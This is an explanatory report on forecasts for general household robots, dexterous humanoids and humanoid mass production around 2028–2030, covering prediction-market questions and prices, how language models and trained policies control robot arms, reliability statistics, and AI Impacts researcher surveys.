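# Forecasts for household and humanoid robots by 2028 to 2030, and what they imply for embodied AI

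## What is being forecast, and the terms the forecasts depend on

Household robots are already common, but nearly all of them do a single job. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review of robot capabilities for the research institute Epoch AI, estimates the combined market for robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers at about $10 billion. A general-purpose household robot would do many chores in homes it has not seen before. Several companies hope to build one as a humanoid, with a torso, arms and a head, on legs or wheels. In early 2026 the company 1X was asking $20,000, or $500 a month, for its humanoid NEO, and the Chinese manufacturer Unitree was asking $13,500 for its G1.

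Researchers call the wider field embodied AI, meaning AI that perceives and acts in the physical world through a body such as a robot. *Embodied AI Agents* (Fung, Bachrach and colleagues, 2025) also applies the term to screen avatars and smart glasses, but excludes robots that a person steers remotely or that follow a fixed program, because they lack autonomy. This exclusion matters for household robots because a remote operator does part of the work for at least one already on offer.

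### Three thresholds

Prediction sites, researchers, market analysts and manufacturers have published forecasts about household and humanoid robots for the years around 2028 to 2030. The forecasts concern three achievements, any of which could arrive without the other two. The first is a reliable general household robot. The second is a dexterous humanoid, meaning one whose hands can handle objects with fine control of contact and force. The third is mass manufacture, meaning factories producing humanoids in the hundreds of thousands, regardless of how buyers use them.

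A household robot does not need a human shape. Physical Intelligence, an American company that trains control models for robots, has shown robot arms putting clothes in a laundry basket and making beds. The company says the homes were not in the training data. With a later model, a robot folded 50 unfamiliar items in an unfamiliar home. Rivière and Denain add that the tidying robot often fails on the first try. If such a machine became reliable, it would meet the household threshold even though it has no head or legs.

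A humanoid can be good with its hands and still be useless in a kitchen. The Chinese battery maker CATL has humanoids inserting connectors into battery packs, and it claims they are 99% reliable at human speed. If that is true, the robots are dexterous, because the connectors hang on flexible cables that twist and sag, which robots handle badly. But a factory, unlike a home, can keep everything else in the scene constant. In September 2025, the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that the first profitable deployment of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away, as Scientific American reported. His forecast was about dexterity and profit, and it did not cover housework.

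Of the terms used in these forecasts, mass manufacture depends least on what the robots can do. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, one question is only whether more than 100,000 humanoids will be in use by 2030. A question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024), counts humanoids sold for domestic tasks, but a sale is little evidence of how well a robot does housework. Rivière and Denain describe a G1 humanoid that watered plants by pouring somewhat at random, sometimes onto the leaves, and each G1 sold still adds one to a count of humanoids.

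Some questions combine all three. Manifold's *Which Company will be the first to sell 100.000 humanoid robots* requires 100,000 sales, a humanoid body and the ability to do a set of household tasks, from a list that includes cooking a meal and changing a toddler's diaper, with no human in the loop. The question's creator ruled out the NEO in October 2025 because people mostly steer it remotely. A joint question can't be more probable than its least probable part, so its market probability is a poor guide to the probability of the other parts.

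### What would count as a reliable household robot

Manifold's *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed* has the most detailed definition of the household threshold. In December 2025, traders put the probability at 49%. Its resolution criteria, which determine whether the forecast came true, set a deadline of 1 January 2030 and fall into four groups.

- **Homes.** The robot must work autonomously in a variety of residences, get through doorways, hallways and multi-level spaces, cope with pets and different floors, and handle fragile objects safely.
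- **Chores.** It must be proficient in at least five complete chores from a list of cleaning, laundry, dishwashing, cooking, plant care and basic pet care.
- **Adaptation.** It must learn a household's routines, follow specific instructions and respond to verbal and non-verbal cues.
- **Reliability.** Its results must match or beat those of most people, within 500% of the average human time. Given full instructions, it may fail at most 5% of the time on average, where a failure is any error that a person would have to fix for the chore to reach even a minimal standard.

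Independent reviews, testimonials or high-quality case studies from real homes must back all this up, and the question writer has discretion over how to resolve the question.

The chore clause is hard to satisfy if each of the six entries in its list counts as one chore. The robot may then skip only one, so it has to manage either cooking or pet care, and its laundry may have to include everything from sorting through ironing to putting clothes away. Rivière and Denain placed cooking at the early research stage in February 2026, when no general robot had made pasta or a salad. On a looser reading, loading a dishwasher might count as a chore by itself, which would make the question much easier. Traders argued over the clause in the comments after Figure released a video of its humanoid Figure 03. One thought ironing was the only part of laundry still missing, and another replied that an edited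 promotional clip shows very little about how the robot would perform in real homes.

The time limit is generous but still rules some things out. Physical Intelligence's and Figure's robots took about five times as long as a person to fold towels, which is right at the limit. Physical Intelligence's robots took at least ten times as long as a person to fold jeans, which is over it.

The question sets no price cap and does not require the robot to be on general sale. When one trader asked about price, another answered that the description set no limit and that people had already bet on that basis. A third thought "satisfaction among users" implied a sale or a lease, but the reply was that a few selected customers, or people renting by the job, would also be users. A small fleet of very expensive machines could therefore resolve the question as YES. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially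 available, general-purpose robot* has nearly the opposite emphasis. It requires a robot on the market for under $20,000 that can learn new tasks from video, and its headline includes no failure rate. The same robot could easily resolve one question as YES and the other as NO.

### How a robot gets its movements

The Manifold criteria count errors that need a person's help, so much depends on who or what chooses the robot's movements. Every modern robot has a fast low-level controller that holds balance and tracks commanded positions, typically 50 to 1,000 times a second according to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a framework paper from the group Grid Robotics. Above that controller, there are three main arrangements for choosing movements, and folding a towel shows how they differ.

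In teleoperation, a person steers the robot remotely. The operator watches a towel through the robot's cameras and moves handheld controllers, and the robot's arms follow. The operator supplies all the judgment, such as knowing that a tug on one corner will make the cloth lie flat. The operator usually can't feel what the robot touches, because there is still no good standard way to send back detailed force information, as IEEE Spectrum explains, and the robot can perform only as well as the person steering it. 1X includes teleoperation in its NEO robot. Buyers schedule a time for a remote operator to do chores in their home, an inconvenience that The NESS (2025) considered a drawback.

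Teleoperation also supplies much of the training data for the second arrangement, a trained policy, which is a program that turns what a robot senses into its next movements. Operators record the same 10- to 30-second activity hundreds of times, and engineers train a neural network to imitate the recordings. The current form is the vision-language-action model, or VLA, which maps camera images and an instruction such as "fold the towel" to movements. Developers usually start from a model already trained on images, text and data from many robots, then tune it for the specific task. For π0, an early VLA from Physical Intelligence, tuning took between about 5 and more than 100 hours of data per task, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field. The finished policy runs without a human operator, processing new camera images and issuing a short burst of movement several times a second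 or faster. This can work very well on a narrow job. The company DYNA Robotics folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and the clients accepted 99% of them. But household laundry is much more varied than those uniform towels.

The third arrangement, direct control by a language model, became a serious option only in September 2026, when OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra outscored 40 trained policies on a simulated benchmark. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026), which reports that test, counts control as direct only if no learned robot policy stands between the language model and the robot and nobody has tuned the model on robot data for the test. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) expresses the same idea as a = π(G, O, h), where at each turn the model π receives the goal G, the current camera view O and the episode history h, and returns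 a command a as structured text.

In Zhang and colleagues' set-up, the model would handle the towel in a loop. It receives three camera images, the positions of both arms and the number of steps it has left. It estimates where a corner of the towel is and calls a tool named move_eef with a target position, an orientation and a gripper opening for one or both arms. Software with no learned parts checks the request, calculates the joint angles and moves the arm. The model then receives new images and a report of how far the arm ended up from its target, and chooses its next action. Each decision by a leading model can take from several seconds to tens of seconds, so the towel has to stay still between moves.

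That slowness is tolerable for work on a table. *Agent as Policy for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) had general models fold a towel with two real arms in this way, and also let them write short programs to compute the motions. The tests covered eight set-ups, including towel folding. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of them, but took tens of minutes and cost tens of dollars, according to Leet, Menon and colleagues in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (2026). Models have done worse with cloth in simulation. In *RoboUniverse-10K* (2026), all four leading models tested failed to fold a towel in half. GPT-6.2 Astra folded it along the diagonal and Claude Opus 5.5 crumpled it.

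The three arrangements overlap. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) tested a hybrid in which a trained policy proposed each movement and Astra either kept or corrected it. In one set of 50 trials, the trained policy supplied about 86% of the control steps. Results also depend heavily on the harness, the software that supplies a model's observations, tools, memory and checks. In *JustRUA*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) changed only the harness, mainly by keeping the full history of the episode, stopping each motion early and giving the model the geometry of the scene. The score on the same simulated benchmark rose from 29.7 to 50.3. A claim that a model can do a chore is therefore usually about the model and its harness together.

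Robots can also need human help only in unusual cases. Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots worked eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for over six months, but that many unusual cases needed a remote operator. An intervention is any human act that rescues, corrects or finishes a robot's task, and the Manifold wording counts remote interventions too.

### What a 5% failure rate means

A robot that does three chores a day and succeeds at 95% of them needs a rescue about once a week on average (21 × 0.05 = 1.05). If the failures are independent, the chance that five chores in a row all succeed is 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 77%, and only about one week in three passes without a rescue. The same multiplication applies to the steps within a chore, so a chore with ten steps that must all work reaches 95% only if each step succeeds about 99.5% of the time.

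| Success rate per chore | Five in a row all succeed | Rescues at three chores a day | Straight successes needed to prove the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | two a week | 29 |
| 95% | 77% | one a week | 59 |
| 99% | 95% | one in five weeks | 299 |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | one in eleven months | 2,995 |

Roboticists whom Rivière and Denain interviewed put reliability in warehouse picking above 99%, possibly at 99.9%. The Manifold bar is well below that, and may be lower still in practice because its wording allows failures "on average". If the average is taken across chores, a robot that fails 1% of the time at four chores and 20% of the time at a fifth passes with an average failure rate of 4.8%.

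The last column of the table shows how much testing it takes to establish a failure rate. If a robot fails 5% of the time, its chance of completing n attempts without a failure is 0.95 to the power n, which first drops below 5% at n = 59. Fifty-nine straight successes therefore show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is under 5%. If one attempt fails, the requirement rises to 93 attempts. A robot that fails only 1% of the time would still have just a 55% chance of completing 59 attempts without a failure.

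Few robot experiments come close to this. Leet and colleagues ran each model 20 times per task, and even a perfect 20 out of 20 would show only that the success rate is above about 86%. With ten attempts, a measured rate near 90% has an uncertainty of about 19 points either way, according to *RoboLab* (2026), which recommends at least 100 attempts per task for conclusions about single tasks. Scoring partial progress instead of only success or failure requires far fewer trials. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review, cites a method that needed 18 graded trials to show a difference between two policies that would take 80 pass-or-fail trials. This helps in comparing robots, but it does not show that a robot finishes 95% of its chores.

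All of these numbers depend on the attempts being independent samples of the conditions that matter, and in a home they mostly are not. According to the review, the strength of a claim about unseen objects depends on how many objects the researchers tried, not how many times they tried each one. The same applies to homes, so 59 successful dishwasher loads in one kitchen are a sample of one kitchen. DYNA's robot once folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate, which is enough trials to establish the rate for napkins but not for a family's laundry. Manifold's criteria call for a variety of residential environments but set no minimum number of homes or attempts, so the author would have to judge how many are enough.

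## Crowd forecasts and prediction markets

Manifold and Metaculus both publish running forecasts for a reliable household robot. In late 2025, their probabilities that one would exist by 2030 differed by about 20 percentage points, perhaps partly because the sites combine users' opinions in different ways.

### How each site arrives at a number

Metaculus forecasters do not stake money. They enter a probability for a yes-or-no question and draw a probability curve over the possible dates for a date question. The site keeps only each person's latest forecast, ranks the forecasts from oldest to newest, and gives the nth one a weight proportional to e^√n, so newer forecasts count for more. For a yes-or-no question, it publishes the weighted median. For a date question, it averages the curves with the same weights and publishes the median of the resulting curve, along with the two dates that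 enclose the middle half of the probability.

A median limits the pull of extreme opinions. On Metaculus' *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook*, a question about a robot cooking in unfamiliar kitchens, 302 people had a median forecast of 26% and a mean of 33.5%, because a minority gave much higher probabilities. The recency weights make the aggregate forecast less stable when few people contribute. Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024), a question about a robot that can change an infant's diaper unassisted, had only 18 forecasters by autumn 2025, and the newest forecast carried about a seventh of the total weight. On the site's household-robot question, which had 53 forecasters, the newest forecast carried about 8%, four times an equal share.

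Even a large group's combined forecast can be out of date. By autumn 2025, 219 people on Metaculus had forecast when a machine would match a kindergartner at building with LEGO, and the middle half of their combined forecast ran from April 2025 to January 2030. At least a quarter of the probability was therefore on dates that had already passed. Some forecasters may have believed it had already happened unnoticed, but it's more likely that even the most recent forecasts were mostly old.

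On Manifold, traders buy YES or NO shares with play money called mana. A YES share pays 1 mana if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 0.49 stands for a 49% chance. Someone who thinks the chance is higher buys YES, which raises the price. A pool of mana attached to each market takes the other side of the trades, and the smaller the pool, the further a given bet moves the price. In Manifold's copy of the cooking question, 12 traders had exchanged a total of 327 mana by September 2025, less than a third of the 1,000 mana that every new user gets for free. Since May, one new trader and 30 mana of betting had moved the price from 28% to 24%.

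The household-robot market is much bigger, with about 540,000 mana traded by late 2025, but a few people with large balances have a lot of influence over it. In an early exchange on Manifold, one trader attributed the price mostly to a single other user. Limit orders, which are standing offers to trade at a fixed price, have a similar effect. In late 2025, one trader had an order to buy 10,000 mana of YES at 46%, and another had an order for 5,000 mana of NO at 55%. Anyone who wanted to push the price below 46% first had to fill the 10,000-mana order. The price also reflects the views of whoever still has mana to bet. The trader behind the YES order wrote on Manifold that they would buy up to 70% if they had infinite mana, and another said they were still confident but "just out of capital".

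The long wait for a result also gives traders less reason to correct a wrong price. A trader who thought in December 2025 that the true probability was 60% could buy YES at 49% and expect to gain about 22%. Over four years, that is about 5% a year, and the trader could earn more by putting the same mana into questions that close within a month.

### The household-robot market through 2025

Four dated copies of the Manifold market show that its price fell during 2025, mostly in the first half of the year.

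| Date | Price of YES | Traders | Mana traded so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 January 2025 | 67% | 560 | 260,000 |
| 12 July 2025 | 52% | 599 | 390,000 |
| 24 November 2025 | 53% | 636 | 540,000 |
| 16 December 2025 | 49% | 640 | 540,000 |

The January price came at the end of a steep rise. In the months before, a trader commented that the market had gone from 40% in August 2024 to 60%. The last drop, from 53% to 49%, took four new traders and less than about 10,000 mana, so it is weak evidence that anyone had changed their mind.

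The price in a market with a fixed deadline should fall somewhat as months pass without a robot, because less time remains for one to arrive. If the robot had the same chance of arriving each month until it arrived, a 67% chance in January 2025 of arrival within the remaining five years would have shrunk to about 60% by mid-December if nothing happened. The passage of time alone therefore explains less than half of the 18-point fall. When one trader wondered why the price had not risen over the past year, another answered that "timelines have extended in general". Figure's launch of Figure 03 in October 2025 did not reverse the trend.

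Traders also disagree in the comments about the obstacles. One argued on Manifold that software is the only bottleneck, because a person steering a robot remotely can already do nearly all of these chores with the same hardware. Another replied, in effect, that the problem is unreliable hardware, not software. This trader wrote that nobody has built a home device with three motorised joints in a row that is as dependable as an ordinary appliance, and that current robots break down because of dirty sensors, worn gripper surfaces and damaged cables. A third thought investors would want to see smaller robots make a lot of money before funding a general one, and that too few product cycles remained before 2030.

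The December 2025 price is nine months older than the first results with GPT-6 Astra controlling robots directly, so it does not reflect them. How much those results should raise the probability of YES depends on which trader was right about the bottleneck. If it is software, a general model that can operate an arm without robot training should raise the probability a lot. If it is hardware, the increase should be much smaller, because a better model does not prevent problems such as kitchen grease on a camera.

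### Price, sale, reliability and proof

Metaculus has a question with nearly the same title as Manifold's, but its forecasters predict a date. In October 2025, the combined forecast of its 53 forecasters gave a 25% chance by 24 April 2029, 50% by August 2032 and 75% by June 2038. Linear interpolation between the first two points gives about 30% by 1 January 2030, compared with roughly 50% among Manifold traders. If the two groups have the same robot in mind, at least one forecast is very inaccurate. Manifold's users may be more optimistic about technology. One trader betting NO found it odd to be among the site's pessimists after being the optimist in almost every group they met in person.

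A looser requirement for reliability raises the forecast a lot. To pass the coffee test, proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a robot must enter an unfamiliar house, find the kitchen and make a cup of coffee. A Manifold question requires one documented success within 20 minutes by the end of 2028, and 22 traders put the probability at 73% in May 2026. In the cooking question on Metaculus, the robot must prepare at least 20 non-trivial dishes across at least three unseen kitchens, after at most a week to learn its way around. It must fail at most 1% of the time and take no more than 130% of a professional cook's time. In December 2024, 308 forecasters put the probability at 26%, with a range of 12% to 54%. The two forecasts are 17 months apart, so progress may explain some of the gap, but the required failure rate must explain a good part of it. Proving a failure rate that low would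 take about 15 rounds of the 20 dishes without a failure.

The choice of average also affects the forecast date. In Manifold's related market, *In what year will a robot be created*, traders bet on ranges of years for the coffee test. In July 2025 its 23 traders gave 38% to 2025–2027 and 33% to 2028–2030. The site displayed a mean date of 6 July 2030, pulled later by a few per cent on the 2040s, while the median falls in early 2029. Readers who compare a Manifold date with a Metaculus date may therefore be comparing a mean with a median.

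Markets also differ in the evidence they require. The creator of Manifold's *By 2030, Humanoid Robots can Fold laundry* said that one genuine demonstration would be enough and that the robot could be specialised. In April 2025, 73 traders put the probability at 66%, even though the robot must fold as fast and as well as the median clothing-store employee. The household-robot market requires independent evidence from real homes, so a launch video isn't enough. After watching such a video, one trader in the coffee market wrote that success seemed likely in 2026, but took it back on learning that the company was collecting training data in its first customers' homes.

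Forecasts of when a robot will be on sale vary widely depending on what it must be able to do. The diaper question requires a robot that the general public can buy and that works reliably, safely and unassisted. In autumn 2025, its median forecast was July 2041. A year earlier, the median of 17 forecasters on Metaculus was June 2040, with the middle half of forecasts between 2033 and 2060. The median had moved 13 months later in about a year, so the expected wait had not shortened. Forecasts are much earlier when the robot must be on sale but need not be reliable. In October 2025, forecasters expected Tesla's humanoid to reach US consumers in May 2029, more than three years before the median date for a reliable household robot.

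Price conditions have become easier to meet. The Metaculus question about a general-purpose robot under $20,000 that learns new tasks from video stood at about 42% to 45% in autumn 2025, with 70 to 72 forecasters, and had reached 74% by 21 July 2026, with 112 forecasters. At least 40 of those forecasts were new, and the newest 40 carry about 90% of the total weight under the recency weights, so the 74% almost entirely reflects opinions from after October 2025.

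The reasons forecasters listed explain some of the rise. Many robots, including humanoids, already cost less than $20,000, Chinese factories are driving prices down, and Physical Intelligence published a new model in April 2026. The price condition is easy to meet, so the uncertain part is learning from video. The only listed reason against was that complex tasks still need teleoperation for training. "Actuator reliability and safety certification delays adoption" appears among the reasons for a higher probability, which looks like a mistake. Uncertainty about the resolution criteria is also listed there, which suggests that some forecasters expect a lenient reading.

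The median forecast is again in the 2030s for a question with a much lower price cap. Metaculus' *When will a general purpose robotic manipulator be available* (2022) requires a price under $1,000 in 2022 dollars, and its 33 forecasters had a median of July 2032 in November 2025.

The question on sales of domestic humanoids has no reliability condition. In October 2025, 23 forecasters on Metaculus estimated that companies would sell 3.47 million humanoids for domestic tasks before 2031. Together with the August 2032 median for a reliable household robot, this implies that people will buy millions of these machines before a reliable one exists. That is possible, because early buyers may accept a robot that needs a lot of help, but the two groups of forecasters may also just disagree. The sales question's title covers sales up to the end of 2030, but its scheduled resolution date is 31 December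 2029, so it's unclear whether sales in 2030 count.

### Tesla and the real-money markets

People have also bet real money on Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus. The betting site Polymarket opened one contract on a consumer launch by 30 June 2026 and another for 31 December 2026. Under the rules in Struct's *Will Tesla release Optimus by December 31, 2026?*, for a launch to count, the general public must be able to buy a bipedal humanoid through an official Tesla channel, with a live checkout or a paid deposit. Robots working in Tesla's factories, trials at other companies and free waiting lists don't count.

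In January 2026, traders put the chance that Tesla would release its Optimus robot for retail sale by June 30 at 6%, according to RoboHorizon's *Prediction Markets Give Optimus a 6% Chance of 2026 Consumer Launch* (2026). A few months earlier, Tesla was rumoured to have ordered $685 million of actuators, the motor units that move a robot's joints, supposedly enough for 180,000 robots. Such an order would be evidence about production, but the contract concerned only retail sale. The contract drew 355 traders and $61,029 in trading, according to Struct's *Will Tesla release Optimus by June 30, 2026?*.

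The December contract has attracted much less trading. By June 2026 it had drawn 104 traders and about $6,000, with $1,455 of liquidity (money available to trade against). Its price peaked at 33% in July and fell to 9% by 24 August, as Benzinga reported in *Elon Musk's Tesla Has 'Massive Advantage' Before Selling Optimus in the Market* (2026). In a market that small, a few traders can cause a swing of that size, and the small stakes give them little reason to be careful.

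The crypto wallet Solflare offers a similar but more loosely worded contract, *Tesla Optimus released this year?*, in which YES wins if Optimus "or another humanoid robot" is on sale to the general public before 31 December 2026. On a literal reading, the Unitree G1 probably meets this condition already. The price was nevertheless 20% on Solflare in February and 17% in June, so traders evidently treat the contract as a bet on Tesla alone. The rules name Tesla as the source that verifies the outcome, which supports the traders' interpretation.

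Tesla had not opened reservations by early November 2026, according to Motor1's *Tesla Could Soon Start Taking Orders For Its Humanoid Robot*. The organiser of a humanoid robotics conference had reported that a waiting list might open in early December. When someone asked on X whether consumers could order an Optimus that month, Tesla chief executive Elon Musk answered "No". In October, Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* that Musk was aiming for customer deliveries in late 2027 and blamed the delay on problems with the hands, durability and AI. These include both the hardware and the software obstacles that Manifold's traders had argued over.

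Musk's new target makes Metaculus' older forecast for Tesla's robot look early. By October 2025, 161 people had forecast when the robot would go on sale to consumers in the United States. Their median was 23 May 2029, and they put a quarter of the probability before 9 July 2027, which is earlier than Musk's target. Removing that quarter and keeping the shape of the rest of the curve moves the median to about the middle of 2031. This correction is rough, because the forecasters might also change the rest of the curve in response to the new target.

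The same site gave Tesla an 18% chance of mass-producing humanoids by the end of 2027. On 4 December 2026, EconoTimes' *Tesla's Optimus Could Reach Large-Scale Production Around Q4 2027, Musk Says* (2026) reported a target of around the fourth quarter of 2027, the last quarter before the question's deadline. A one-quarter delay would be enough for the question to resolve NO, and Musk had just postponed deliveries, so his new date is a poor reason for a forecast much above 18%.

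### What the resolved questions show

The crowd's record on robots is short and consists of easy cases. Polymarket's 6% for a June 2026 launch was a good forecast, since Tesla was still not taking orders in November, but it looked less than six months ahead and concerned one company's plans. A group of 140 Metaculus forecasters gave China a 95% chance of mass-producing humanoids by the end of 2025, but the copy on Metaculus that shows this figure dates from October 2025. With less than three months left, such a forecast mostly reflects current news, and even a YES would be little evidence that forecasters can predict robots five years ahead.

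Manifold's general record is better documented, at least by its own account. Manifold says on its laundry market that its forecasts are on average within 4 percentage points of the true probability, and that it outperformed all other prediction markets on the 2022 US midterm elections. Elections have a fixed date and an official count, whereas the household-robot question depends on one person's judgement of reviews from real homes and can't enter the calibration record until it resolves.

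## Surveys of researchers and the forecasts of individual roboticists

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, surveys only people who have recently published AI research, whereas anyone can forecast on Manifold or Metaculus. Katja Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she led the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 answers of 2,778 researchers who had published in the previous year at one of five leading conferences or in one leading journal.

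AI Impacts collected answers for the fourth round of its survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. It emailed 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business publication Portfolio. It analysed 1,580 of the replies after excluding people it had invited by mistake.

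### Dates for folding, building, running and wiring

In the 2023 round of its survey, AI Impacts asked when each of 39 tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. Four of the tasks are relevant to household and humanoid robots.

| Task | Standard | Even odds of being feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Folding laundry | As well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee | By 2033 at the latest |
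| Assembling LEGO | Any set, from the pieces and instructions, with robot hardware not built for the job | By 2033 at the latest |
| Running 5 km | A two-legged robot beats the fastest human runners through city streets | By 2033 at the latest |
| Wiring a house | Physically installs the electrical wiring in a new home | About 2040 |

Grace and colleagues list six tasks that respondents expected to take more than ten years. Wiring a house is the only physical one, and the other five are research tasks, such as proving publishable theorems. Wiring is probably a better stand-in for housework than folding is, because an electrician does many different jobs, from drilling to pulling cable through walls, in buildings with different layouts, while someone folding shirts in a shop repeats one motion at a table. Wiring also has to meet safety rules, though, so its forecast date may be late for reasons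 that don't apply to tidying a bedroom.

These dates are for what is "feasible," so they are earlier than dates for a product would be. A laboratory that could build a laundry robot within a year may never do so, and a robot that works in the laboratory may be years from working in a family's home. Forecasts of feasibility are also hard to score, because nobody can observe what a laboratory could have done.

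AI Impacts asked each respondent about only four tasks, so each task received about 250 answers. A respondent might put the chance of a laundry robot at 10% within three years, 50% within eight and 90% within twenty. The researchers fitted a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with a long tail of late dates, to each person's three estimates. They then averaged the curves and reported the year in which the average reaches 50%.

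Averaging of this kind can produce unstable dates when respondents disagree. Suppose half are sure that a task will be feasible in five years and the other half are sure it will take thirty. The average probability reaches 50% in year five and stays there until year thirty, so one changed answer could move the published date by 25 years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that fitting and averaging both involve judgement calls and favours showing the range of individual answers.

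Researchers' forecasts for physical tasks vary widely. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a paper on surveys of machine-learning researchers, includes a table of answers that appears to come from the 2016 round. Only 17 people estimated the chance of a laundry-folding machine within five years. Their answers ranged from 0% to 100%, with a median of 50% and the middle half between 10% and 60%. The median rose to 80% for ten years. For a LEGO task, the medians of another 17 answers were 30% at five years and 60% at ten.

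If the table does date from 2016, the ten-year forecast period ends in 2026. Robots from Physical Intelligence and Figure have folded laundry several times more slowly than a person, so the 80% forecast looks too high, although a single miss is weak evidence against it. The average of 17 answers this scattered could also easily be off by 15 percentage points by chance. With 250 answers per task in 2023, that error falls to about four points, so sampling noise is a minor problem in the later rounds compared with the choice of respondents and the wording of the questions.

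### The running task and the Beijing half-marathon

Respondents in 2016 expected the 5 km race to be about twelve years away, roughly twice as far off as folding clothes. Robots have instead made much faster progress at running than at folding clothes.

The survey task, in which a robot must beat the fastest human runners over 5 km, is probably feasible now or close to it, about seven years before the latest date that the 2023 answers imply. The evidence is the 2026 humanoid half-marathon in Beijing, which more than 100 teams entered. The market research firm IDC reported in *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) that some of the robots ran faster than humans and that the phone maker Honor won, but it gives no finishing times and does not say which humans it means. The best men run 5 km on the road in under 13 minutes, or more than 23 km/h, and run a half-marathon, which is about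 four times as long, a little more slowly. A robot that beat elite runners in Beijing would therefore have to go somewhat faster over 5 km, but it could do so on one battery, whereas teams in the half-marathon could swap theirs.

The race also tested autonomous navigation. According to IDC, 38% of the teams used fully autonomous navigation, so most still needed some human help to get round the course. The winning robot navigated autonomously. The organisers weighted the scores, so the winner was not necessarily the first to finish.

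None of this shows much about how well robots can use their hands. A running robot touches the ground only with its feet, and the surface changes little from one step to the next. Engineers can simulate this contact well enough to train robots on it, and IDC credits reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) in simulation, together with recordings of human movement, for much of the improvement in balance and gait. A hand emptying a dishwasher has to grip objects that differ in shape, weight and surface, and wet glass slips. Simulators reproduce this kind of contact much less well, and there is far less recorded data to learn from. The same IDC article that describes breakthroughs in running says only that dexterous hands are "poised for rapid development".

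Researchers expected robots to master laundry before running, so the half-marathon result is evidence that they misjudged the relative difficulty of hands and legs. If they made the same mistake in 2023, the survey's dates for laundry and LEGO are too early, and the half-marathon is a reason to move those dates later, even though it was a success for robots. This inference rests on one pair of tasks, and it would no longer be convincing if a robot matched a shop employee at folding in the next year or two.

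### Every task by 2042, every occupation by 2098

AI Impacts also asks when machines will outperform people at everything, using two definitions. "High-level machine intelligence" arrives when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. For both, AI Impacts asks respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption.

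| Answers collected | Respondents | Even odds for every task | Even odds for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation, and the forecast dates for the two should be nearly the same. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the dates differ, and Portfolio reports that the latest round also leaves the gap unexplained. One possibility Grace and colleagues offer is that only respondents asked about tasks were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. Another is that respondents asked about occupations first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be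 automated, which may have made automation seem harder.

Some respondents may also have read "occupation" as requiring adoption, despite the instruction. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make this mistake in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the think tank RAND. They describe the occupation estimate as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", which the survey's definition rules out. Language models drafted most of the report, and the error remained after human researchers checked and revised it.

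Another possible explanation, which Grace and colleagues suggest, is that respondents pictured physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks. In that case, the 2042 date is mainly a forecast about software, and the 2098 date includes plumbing, nursing and cleaning. A household robot could then still be decades away even if the 2042 forecast is right.

The jobs that respondents expected to be automated last don't fit this explanation well. The most common category in 2023 was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77, healthcare with 56, management with 49, and arts and media with 39. Respondents who saw manual dexterity as the main obstacle would probably have named construction, repair or cleaning more often, but none of these is in the top five. Respondents may have favoured jobs like their own, and healthcare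 does include a lot of physical work. Even so, the answers suggest that many AI researchers think of automation as a problem of reasoning and creativity, and that few had robots in mind under either heading.

On the task question, the 2023 respondents gave a 10% chance that machines would beat people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A straight line between those points gives about 16% by 2030. Housework is one of those tasks, so if respondents took the question literally, the chance that a reliable household robot is feasible by 2030 can't be lower than that. Manifold's 49% and Metaculus's roughly 30% are both above this floor, so it doesn't help to choose between them. If respondents left physical work out, their answers set no floor for household robots.

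Another difference in wording moves the dates by almost two decades. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents for the years in which the chance of a milestone being reached would be 10%, 50% and 90%. It gave the other half fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and asked for the chance by each year. The first group's answers put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. The survey's 2047 date gives the two groups equal weight. The first group's answers alone would have given 2040, and the second group's 2057. Sarma and colleagues put the typical effect of framing at 10 to 15 years. Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate.

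If framing stretched the wiring answers in the same proportion, the 2040 date would be a blend of roughly 2035 and 2047. This calculation is rough, but it shows that the dates for physical tasks are not precise to within a few years, so a difference of two or three years between laundry and LEGO, for example, would mean almost nothing.

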